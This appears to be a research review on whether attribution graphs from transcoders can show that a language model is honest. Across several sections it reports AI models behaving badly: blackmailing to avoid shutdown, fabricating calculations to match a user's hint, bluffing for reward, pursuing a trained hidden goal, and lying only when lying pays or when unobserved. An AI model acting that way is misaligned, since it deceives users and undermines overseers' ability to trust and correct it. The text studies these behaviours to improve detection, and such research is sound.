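Scores have since improved on small open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the activity, about the same as Haiku's if both groups normalise the error in the same way. A transcoder can evidently miss a fifth of the variance and still produce a high-scoring graph. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they still use reconstruction error as a stand-in.

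A good average score can hide a failure on one subject. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited single facts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then drew graphs of the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. Over 20 trials, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. They conclude that the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer explain. On prompts about other facts, neither score changed much.

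If further training taught a model to lie about one topic, a transcoder trained on the earlier model would probably do worst on that topic and score normally elsewhere. This drop could help researchers detect the change if they happened to test prompts on that topic. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma 3 model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing reasoning that never mentions them. They then used transcoders trained on the unmodified model as anomaly detectors.

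### How the original model responds to interventions

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the local replacement model responds to interventions as the original does. In evaluations that centre on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in the graph in turn, and recorded how later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph's ranking of the effects was exactly right. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. But the comparison left out whether each effect was positive or negative, which matters for the Jordan circuit because it depends on some features suppressing others.

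A more demanding test is to make the same change in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then compare the effects layer by layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the error must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this point most of the error was in the direction of the effects, and their sizes were about right.

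The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the sizes of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause this. When a change increases the original model's activity, that model rescales it, but the local replacement model keeps using the old scale. Larger transcoders do not seem to help. The largest reconstructed the model's activity best but were, if anything, slightly less faithful under intervention.

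These results look worse than the published case studies, in which most interventions had the expected effect. One reason is that the case studies test easier predictions. Researchers change a whole group of features, check that the effect goes in the right direction, and typically choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. Success shows that the features can affect the answer in the predicted way, but not that the graph could predict how much changing one feature would change a second feature ten layers later.

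A graph that captures only part of the model's computation can still support some claims. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph shows one path working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91, so the graph is not exact. Even so, only the last digit changed, which is hard to explain unless the model computes it at least partly separately. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing what the error nodes contain, because the experiment was on Haiku itself. Neither does the finding that suppressing the "known answer" features stops Haiku from saying "Basketball".

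A partial mechanism can more easily establish that certain features helped produce an answer than that the answer was honest. Discovering another cause wouldn't change the fact that those features helped, but it could show that the model gave the answer partly because the user wanted to hear it, and not only because it represented the answer as true. Interventions can confirm the causes that researchers have found, but they can't rule out one that nobody has identified. A graph with a replacement score of 0.61 leaves much of the model's computation unexplained, so it could miss such a cause.

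Interventions are also needed because an active feature may have no effect on the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both were active on text about green and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change the answer. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

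In the same collection, researchers tested several desperation-related features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one feature led the model to blackmail. The others had no such effect, and they connected to features about merely discussing desperation. Someone who finds an active "honesty" feature in a graph should therefore check whether it affects the answer and on which kinds of prompt it does so.

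### Error nodes, frozen attention and inactive features

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. The graph contains features for refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so researchers can't trace what in the request caused the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

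Investigations of honesty are likely to run into this problem because the prompts of interest are often unusual. A model might lie only when its instructions conflict in a strange way, or when it represents the user as unable to check the answer. If the transcoder has no feature for such a condition, the condition's influence will appear as error in the graph. Researchers would know that something they can't interpret affected the answer, but they couldn't tell from the error whether it was a condition that leads the model to lie or a harmless quirk of the prompt.

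Frozen attention can hide the deciding step even when there are few error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, offering 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C. It answered "B". The graph shows that a feature for text following "(b)" promotes the token "B". It doesn't show how the model picked 1945, because that choice affects which option the model attends to, and the graph takes the attention pattern as given.

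The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role in the answer. The researchers suggest that attention picks out the option with these features, though they say this involves a good deal of conjecture. If the features track what the model represents as true, the graph left out the kind of evidence that a claim about honesty needs.

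If the user had added, "I'm fairly sure it's B," the model might have attended to option B either because the model represented 1945 as correct or because the user favoured B. The graph could be the same in both cases if they differ only in what directs the attention.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made progress on this limitation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding these to attribution graphs. This is difficult because an attention score depends on two positions in the text, so each contribution belongs to a pair of features. If 235 features are active at each position, there can be more than 55,000 pairs for a single attention head and a single pair of positions. Heads are also hard to label. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which introduces a tool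 for visualising them, notes that a head can behave quite differently on a narrow dataset than on text in general.

Others are also trying to replace attention with interpretable features. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this for GPT-2. But many graphs still have the original limitation. For example, the library that Draye and colleagues released in 2026 keeps attention frozen, and they list adding attention as future work.

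The graph also omits inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features in the Jordan case. A graph could therefore have completeness and replacement scores of 1 and still leave out the features whose suppression explains the answer.

When researchers have no matching prompt to compare, Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that turn on as a result. This might have found the "can't answer" features, because the "known answer" features were suppressing them. It would be less likely to find a mechanism for lying that is off because nothing in the prompt triggers it, since no active feature would be suppressing that mechanism.

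### When the transcoder skips a step

A transcoder can reproduce every MLP output perfectly and still have the mechanism wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate this with a two-layer network that they built by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons that detect the ways an XOR can be true. One of them computes ReLU(a − b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, which leaves a positive number only if both XORs are true.

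They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. The first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and produced the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two steps.

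A graph from the cross-layer transcoder would have no reconstruction error, so its completeness and replacement scores would be perfect. It would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. But in the real network, the second-layer neuron depends on the first layer's results, and the network can't compute the answer without that neuron. The scores would not reveal the graph's mistake, though an intervention on the connection between the layers would.

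The training loss encourages such shortcuts because its sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the combined length is √9 = 3. Nine separate features writing one such vector each would have a total length of 9. Having an already active early feature write to later layers as well therefore adds little to the penalty, even if the real model computes those later outputs from an intermediate step.

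The evidence from real models is less direct. When Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the small version of GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, which did not happen with separate transcoders. In graphs of Gemma 2, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with separate transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

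They also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model memorised the text and looks it up. The graph from separate transcoders suggests that general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for words like "sell". When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same features had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

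This is good evidence that the verb features exist and affect the output. It doesn't settle which graph is right overall, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer one might be right. Their toy network has only 16 inputs, so a lookup table is easy to learn, but one may be impractical for most of what a language model does. A reader who commented on the work tried a version of their proposed fix, penalising each written vector separately, on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

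Switching to separate transcoders does not solve the problem either. A toy model in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that transcoders can diverge from the real mechanism even on a task as simple as computing an absolute value. Other circuit methods have similar problems. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence of this in models trained to have few connections, which researchers had hoped would be easier to understand. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

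Skipped steps matter more for honesty than for many other questions. A model might retrieve an answer that it represents as true, and a later step might then determine whether it reports that answer. A transcoder that links the question directly to the answer could leave this later step out of the graph. For the Jordan prompt, the graph would then show a short path from his name to "Basketball" whether or not the model had such a step.

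### Tracing the model's own neurons

Researchers could trace the model's own neurons instead of the substitute. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so this approach leaves no reconstruction gap and doesn't rely on a transcoder that might have learned a shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues considered it in 2025, but in their evaluations transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

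Part of the change comes from looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama 3.1 model that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

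Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron-level graph of the answer "Basketball" might therefore be readable but spread over many small contributions. It would still need a separate account of attention, and it could miss neurons that are inactive on the Jordan prompt but would matter on another.

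Understanding individual neurons might not be enough to rule out a dishonest mechanism, because the mechanism could depend on how neurons combine. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises this concern in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda expects it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers partly understand what each neuron does. In the article's example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

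## Whether a dishonest model could produce the same graph

Even if an attribution graph is accurate, so that every step it shows took place in the original model, the second premise still requires the process to be honest. Two models could both answer "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan played. Model A says what it represents as true. Model B does too, but only when lying would bring it no advantage. If a lie about Jordan would earn a higher reward and seemed likely to succeed, B would name another sport.

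Both models answer the plain question honestly, but by the definition in Friedl and colleagues, only A is an honest agent, because B would not answer honestly under every distribution of inputs. A graph of the answer "Basketball" can therefore support a claim about the model's honesty only to the extent that it would differ between A and B.

### When B's condition would leave a trace

The graphs might differ, depending on how B implements its condition. B might check on every prompt whether it would gain from lying, and answer truthfully only when a feature representing "nothing to gain here" activates. That feature would be active on the Jordan question and would push the model towards "Basketball", so B's graph would contain a node that A's lacks. Researchers would still have to notice the node and label it correctly.

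B could also tell the truth by default and have a feature for "a lie would be advantageous" that overrides the default. This feature is off on the Jordan question, so the graph omits it, as it omits all inactive features. In principle, someone could build such a B from A by adding one neuron that stays off unless a lie would be advantageous. When that neuron is off, the rest of the activity in the two models would be identical, and so would their graphs. A better transcoder would not reveal the difference, because the inactive neuron would produce no activity for it to reconstruct.

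In intermediate cases, the condition is active but cannot be read from the graph. It might work through attention, which the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do not explain, or it might be part of an error node.

### Models that are truthful until a lie pays

Training can produce models that resemble B. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models on logic puzzles with a reward that could favor bluffing. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The answer "derivable" earned b even without a valid proof. The answer "underivable" earned r, but only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. If the model writes an acceptable list with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, while a bluff always earns b. One starting model had p = 0.77, so honesty earned more on average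 only if r was more than 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3 times b.

Models learned to call nearly all of the underivable puzzles derivable when pr was well below b, but no run ended with the model bluffing on most of them when pr was greater than b. On derivable puzzles, both honest and bluffing models answered "derivable" at least 97.5% of the time, so a test of only those puzzles would hardly distinguish them.

The bluffing models are cruder than B, since they give almost the same verdict whatever the puzzle. But they seem to have kept information that their verdicts no longer reflect. Before the reward training began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When they applied it to ten bluffing models, it still distinguished a derivable puzzle from an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. However, its scores for underivable puzzles had moved towards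 "derivable", so at the original cutoff it misclassified more than half of them. This makes it less clear which answer the models represented as true.

Changing a sentence in the prompt is sometimes enough to make a model that answers truthfully give false answers. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) had small vision-language models report the position of a red circle to a client who would move to whatever number they gave. When the stated payoff rewarded accuracy, two Qwen models gave the true position for all 120 images. When it rewarded a report three units to one side, and the prompt gave the position in words, both models shifted their reports by exactly three units in all 120 scenes. Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent, and the models may have treated the payoff as an instruction.

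Larger models do something similar. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, asked eight models to report a number to someone who would act on it. With no conflict of interest, every model reported the number exactly. When the payoff favoured a slightly higher action, they mostly reported the true number plus the difference. A receiver who knows this can subtract the difference, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about situations where vagueness would benefit them.

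### How much a clean trace is worth

Call a trace clean if it shows a sensible route to the true answer and no sign of a condition like B's. Bayes' rule gives its value as evidence:

odds of A after the trace = odds of A before × Pr(clean | A) / Pr(clean | B).

Suppose A and B are the only possibilities and a researcher starts out 80% confident that the model is like A, which is odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. Suppose also that a clean trace is 95% likely under A, because even an honest model's graph sometimes contains something odd, and 90% likely under B. These numbers are only illustrative. The new odds are

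4 × 0.95/0.90 ≈ 4.22,

or a probability of 81%. The trace has added about one percentage point.

A suspicious trace would change the probability much more. On the same numbers, it is 5% likely under A and 10% likely under B, so it would halve the odds and lower the probability from 80% to 67%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that if they found no problem in a model using their methods, that would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, since they could easily have missed the problem.

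Twenty clean traces of sports trivia provide less evidence than multiplying their ratios implies. Multiplying gives (0.95/0.90)²⁰ ≈ 2.95, which would raise the odds to about 11.8 and the probability to 92%. But this assumes that the traces are independent once the type of model is fixed, and these are not. If B's condition is invisible on one question about a famous athlete because nothing in the question rewards lying, it will be invisible on the other nineteen for the same reason.

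In the extreme case, the 90% means that nine in ten models like B never show their condition in traces of easy questions, while the tenth always does. If the odd traces under A also all come from one model in twenty, twenty clean traces are as likely as one under both A and B. The probability therefore stays at 81% however many easy questions the researchers trace.

This depends on the guess that B would produce a clean trace 90% of the time. If the true figure were 20%, a single clean trace would raise the probability from 80% to 95%. Experiments on models that misbehave give some idea of which figure is more realistic.

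### Real and invented calculations

Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its working for a maths problem. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it computing the square root of 64. In another, it needed cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, only what looks like a guess.

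In the third case Anthropic describes, the user gives the model an incorrect hint. The model again had to compute cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 lead to a feature for dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing these features moved the model's response away from 0.8. The model had worked out which cosine would produce the user's answer and presented that number as the result of a calculation.

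The graphs also predicted how the model would respond to other hints. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

This is good evidence that graphs can distinguish a calculation from a fabrication, but weaker evidence that they would expose B, because Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find. They also can't rule out that the model did some calculation in the cosine case that the graph missed. The graph of the third case doesn't explain why the model used the hint, since that depends on attention. The corresponding step in B, whatever makes it tell the truth on one prompt and lie on another, is the one that matters most.

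The same model produced all three cases, which also shows how little one clean trace can reveal about a model. A researcher who had traced only the square root would have had a clean graph from a model that invents calculations when a problem is too hard. Nothing suggests that Haiku weighs the advantages of lying, but whether it described its working honestly depended on the problem, and the clean graph did not show that.

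Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could serve as an automatic test. Some later work uses the shape of the graph for this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a reasoning step is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) finds that when a model answers from retrieved documents, correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones. Such classifiers could help detect errors, but A and B both answer an easy question correctly, so detecting errors would not distinguish them.

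### A goal that was active in every conversation

A more encouraging result comes from a model that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained in 2025 to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. The training data described a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also exploited others that it had only read about. When asked for a poem, for example, it added verses about the poem itself at the end.

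Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature that represents the biases. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but on only one without that format. That one was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases is about poetry. Five related features were also active far more often with the conversation format.

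These features affected what the model wrote. Suppressing them lowered the probability that the model would begin its extra verses from about 48% to 12%. In another example, the model listed some law schools and then changed the subject. In 42% of sampled continuations it urged the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime, and in 56% it urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

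So the goal was detectable even in conversations that gave the model no occasion to pursue it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training tied the biases to the assistant character because this was the simplest mechanism. If B's condition arose in the same way, it would be active on the Jordan question too, and the probability of a clean trace under B would be much lower than 90%.

Caution is warranted because the researchers knew what the goal was, and because their transcoder's training data included the fictional documents describing it, from which the transcoder could learn a matching feature. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether their methods could find subtler goals that no document in the training data spells out. A condition that B learned gradually from rewards would be such a goal.

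The other reason is that a trained behaviour can partly bypass the goal. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, while stronger pathways ran from features for herbs and other ordinary cooking topics. Training had apparently linked chocolate directly to the model's handling of recipes. The goal still mattered, since suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". But if training strengthened such a habit enough, the model might produce it without the goal. A model that had learned to lie about one topic by habit might have no feature for the advantage of lying, and a graph on any other topic would look normal.

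### Features labelled as deceptive

Researchers can search for features of deception in general, without starting from a known goal. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) did this in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They used attribution graphs to pick out 112 features by hand. The ten most common each appeared on 55% to 95% of the prompts, and suppressing those ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it.

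Strengthening the same features made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding it. The ten features therefore do not simply turn deception on or off. Lim and colleagues also began their search from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "private", so the features may represent the instruction to keep a secret, which nobody would give B.

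*The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined lies that models told to win a game. Most of the features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during these lies, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The labels were generated automatically and may be wrong, but anyone relying on them would have seen little sign of dishonesty while the model was lying. B could therefore be quite likely to produce a clean trace even on a prompt where it lies.

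Anthropic used attribution graphs, among other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's researchers had detected internal signals of manipulation and concealment in Claude Mythos Preview that did not always appear in its responses. Such findings show that these methods can catch real problems, but not how often they miss them. The value of a graph that shows no sign of dishonesty depends on that miss rate.

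### Comparing a report with the behaviour it describes

A different approach is to check whether a model's description of its behaviour comes from the same internal source as the behaviour itself. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to attributes such as noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, which they had never trained it to report.

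The model learned to make good choices before it learned to report accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the character's hidden preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences that its choices revealed. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one model from the early stage and one from the late stage, and trained both on the choices of the same new character. All 64 models chose well, but only those from the late stage reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of a model's newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most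 on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it relied most on layer 49 in the others.

Because these differences were measured between known groups, we can use them to estimate a rough likelihood ratio. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with the spread that Atkinson and colleagues report, an accurate reporter would be about 11 times as likely as an inaccurate one to score 0.34. This is much stronger evidence than a clean trace of an easy question, for which the ratio is 1.06.

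The ratio would probably be lower outside the experiment, because the researchers kept only pairs with a large difference in accuracy. They caution that their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones, since the scores overlap. They also don't treat a low score as strong evidence of an inaccurate report, because some low-scoring models may be what they call correct confabulators, which give accurate reports through a mechanism unconnected to the behaviour. When they compared 100 characters within a single model, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

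The inaccurate models were probably not lying either. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that those models stored the preferences too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use them. Their method could help identify a model that gives true answers by coincidence, such as one that always bluffs "derivable". It would not expose B on an easy question, because B's answer to such a question comes from what it represents as true.

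### Prompts on which lying would pay

To separate A from B, researchers have to give the model a reason to lie. Suppose that on a prompt where lying would benefit the model, a truthful answer with a clean trace is 90% likely under A and 30% likely under B. The likelihood ratio is 3, so one such result raises the odds of A from 4:1 to 12:1, and its probability from 80% to 92%. It would take twenty independent traces of easy questions to provide as much evidence.

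*The MASK Benchmark* contains suitable pairs of prompts, in which a model is first pressured to lie about a proposition and then asked about it three times without the pressure. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), even state-of-the-art models readily lie in these conditions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played games in which breaking a public promise could benefit them, and their average lying rate was 56.6%. A model that lies this openly can be caught without a graph, because its answers contradict each other.

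A graph is more useful when the model tells the truth under pressure to lie. The model might do so because it is like A, or because it is like B and represents the situation as a test in which lying would gain it nothing. The second possibility is realistic enough that Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measure the effect in scenarios designed to tempt it.

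Researchers could do the same with a traced answer. They would ask the question with and without an incentive to lie, compare the two graphs, and look for features that represent the incentive or the possibility of a test. Then they would suppress the features that represent a test. If the model then lied, its honesty had depended on the prospect of being caught. If it still answered truthfully, that would favour A, provided that the researchers had found the right features and the incentive was strong enough to make B lie.

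## How the studied prompts were chosen

The third premise is that the studied prompts are representative of the prompts the conclusion is about. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim this for their examples. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. The published case studies come from that quarter.

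One of those case studies examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The model often activates features for possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model's preferred word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. But they found such planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. If researchers found an honest mechanism on half of a set of prompts, they would face the same uncertainty about the other half.

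### Four filters

Researchers select at four points between everything a model might be asked and the diagram that a reader sees.

Lindsey and colleagues concentrated on simple prompts, such as one-line questions about athletes and state capitals, to avoid the worst problems with their method. They did not draw prompts at random from what users ask. The one-quarter figure is therefore a success rate on prompts that researchers chose to trace, and the rate on ordinary conversations could well be lower. Many of those conversations would be too long to trace, since in 2025 the method handled only about a hundred tokens.

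Some of the prompts researchers try turn out not to be traceable. Lindsey and colleagues list failures on long prompts, prompts with obscure names or disguised wording, answers that depend on many internal steps, and answers that copy a word from earlier in the text. The method also does badly when the model's decision can't be tied to a single token, and when researchers want to explain why a model did *not* do something.

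Researchers next choose which traceable cases are interesting enough to publish. This choice may favour misbehaviour, because an invented calculation makes a better case study than a correct answer reached in the obvious way. The published cases include several false or fabricated answers as well as honest-looking ones, but because they were selected for interest, they don't show how often Haiku makes things up or how often it is honest.

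Finally, researchers decide which parts of the graph to keep. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a public example in which a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph for this prompt has 1,182 features, even after they discard the least influential ones. A hand-made diagram for the same prompt keeps 21 features in five groups. The diagram's replacement score is 0.30, so only 30% of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through its features.

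Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, and the parts a diagram omits may matter. For example, a diagram of the answer "Basketball" could reasonably leave out a weak feature representing what the user hopes to hear, but that feature would matter to someone asking whether the answer was honest.

### What a traceable quarter can establish

Suppose that researchers can trace a share q of a model's answers in some population. Let t be the honest share of the traceable answers and u the honest share of the rest. The honest share of all answers is

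h = q × t + (1 − q) × u.

If a quarter of the answers are traceable and every one of those is honest, then q = 0.25 and t = 1, so

h = 0.25 + 0.75u.

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the honest share of all answers could be anything from 25% to 100%. Tracing more answers from the same quarter doesn't narrow this range, because the width of the range is 1 − q. Tools that could trace a larger share of answers would narrow it. If 90% of answers were traceable and all of those were honest, the overall share would be at least 90%.

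The bottom of the range is unrealistic for most models and uses, because people would notice if three quarters of a chatbot's answers were dishonest. But ruling it out takes evidence from behaviour, not the graphs. Concluding that 99% of all answers are honest would require knowing that at least 98.7% of the untraceable ones are, since (0.99 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.987, and anyone who knew that would have little need for the graphs.

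The usual way to close the gap is to assume that the untraceable answers are about as honest as the traceable ones. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* discusses the same kind of assumption in biology and economics. For example, a welfare-to-work programme may succeed in a pilot, but the people later offered it can differ from the pilot group in ways that affect whether it works. The assumption is especially hard to check directly in language models, because researchers would have to know how the model produces the answers they can't trace.

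The answers most likely to be strategically dishonest may be among the hardest to trace. A model has a motive for strategic deception only if something in its situation makes lying worthwhile, and describing such a situation often takes far more than a hundred tokens. The model may also have to combine instructions, earlier messages and guesses about what the user can check, which involves attention and long chains of internal steps. Deception by omission is harder still to trace, because the researcher has to ask why the model didn't mention something.

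Lies could also be easier to trace than truthful answers. A lie can be as short as "No", which gives researchers an obvious token to trace, and it may require an extra step that stands out in the graph. When Haiku worked backwards from a user's incorrect hint, the path from the hint to the fabricated number was fairly easy to see. Many untraceable answers are harmless, such as a name copied from a long document.

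Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are dishonest and that researchers can trace a quarter of the honest ones. Of 10,000 answers, 9,900 are honest and 2,475 of those are traceable. If only 5% of the 100 dishonest answers are traceable, the traced set contains 5 dishonest answers out of 2,480, or 0.2%, and dishonesty looks a fifth as common as it is. If half of the dishonest answers are traceable, the traced set contains 50 out of 2,525, or 2%, and dishonesty looks twice as common as it is. The first error seems more likely for strategic deception, and the second is perhaps more likely for small fabrications, but nobody has measured either.

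### The case for case studies

Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that certain mechanisms exist, which doesn't require a random sample. If Haiku fabricated a calculation on one prompt, it can fabricate calculations, however many other prompts the researchers tried first. They compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it.

Selected cases are therefore better for finding dishonesty than for certifying honesty, because one confirmed lie refutes the claim that a model never lies, even if researchers went looking for that lie.

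The researchers say they tried to run intervention experiments only after choosing a case, so each experiment could have counted against the explanation. If they had run experiments on many prompts and published only the successful ones, those successes would be weak evidence for the explanations. Choosing the case first makes the explanation of a given example more credible, but it doesn't make the example typical. The researchers didn't formally preregister their hypotheses, so readers have to rely on their description of the process.

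### Finding patterns by searching for them

Searching many structures for an explanation also creates a risk that the explanation is a coincidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of producing at least one.

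The paper reproduces the effect in the language model BERT, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The researchers deliberately left out the correction, which they expect would remove these correlations. The paper also cites cases that are harder to fix, in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in untrained networks and circuit methods found explanations for random networks.

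An attribution graph has many nodes where such coincidences could occur. After default pruning, the graph that Ameisen and colleagues traced for the acronym prompt had 55 nodes. If each node independently had a 2% chance of looking relevant to honesty by accident, the chance of finding at least one such node would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁵ ≈ 67%. The researcher also chooses how to group and name the nodes, which makes a coincidence easier to find.

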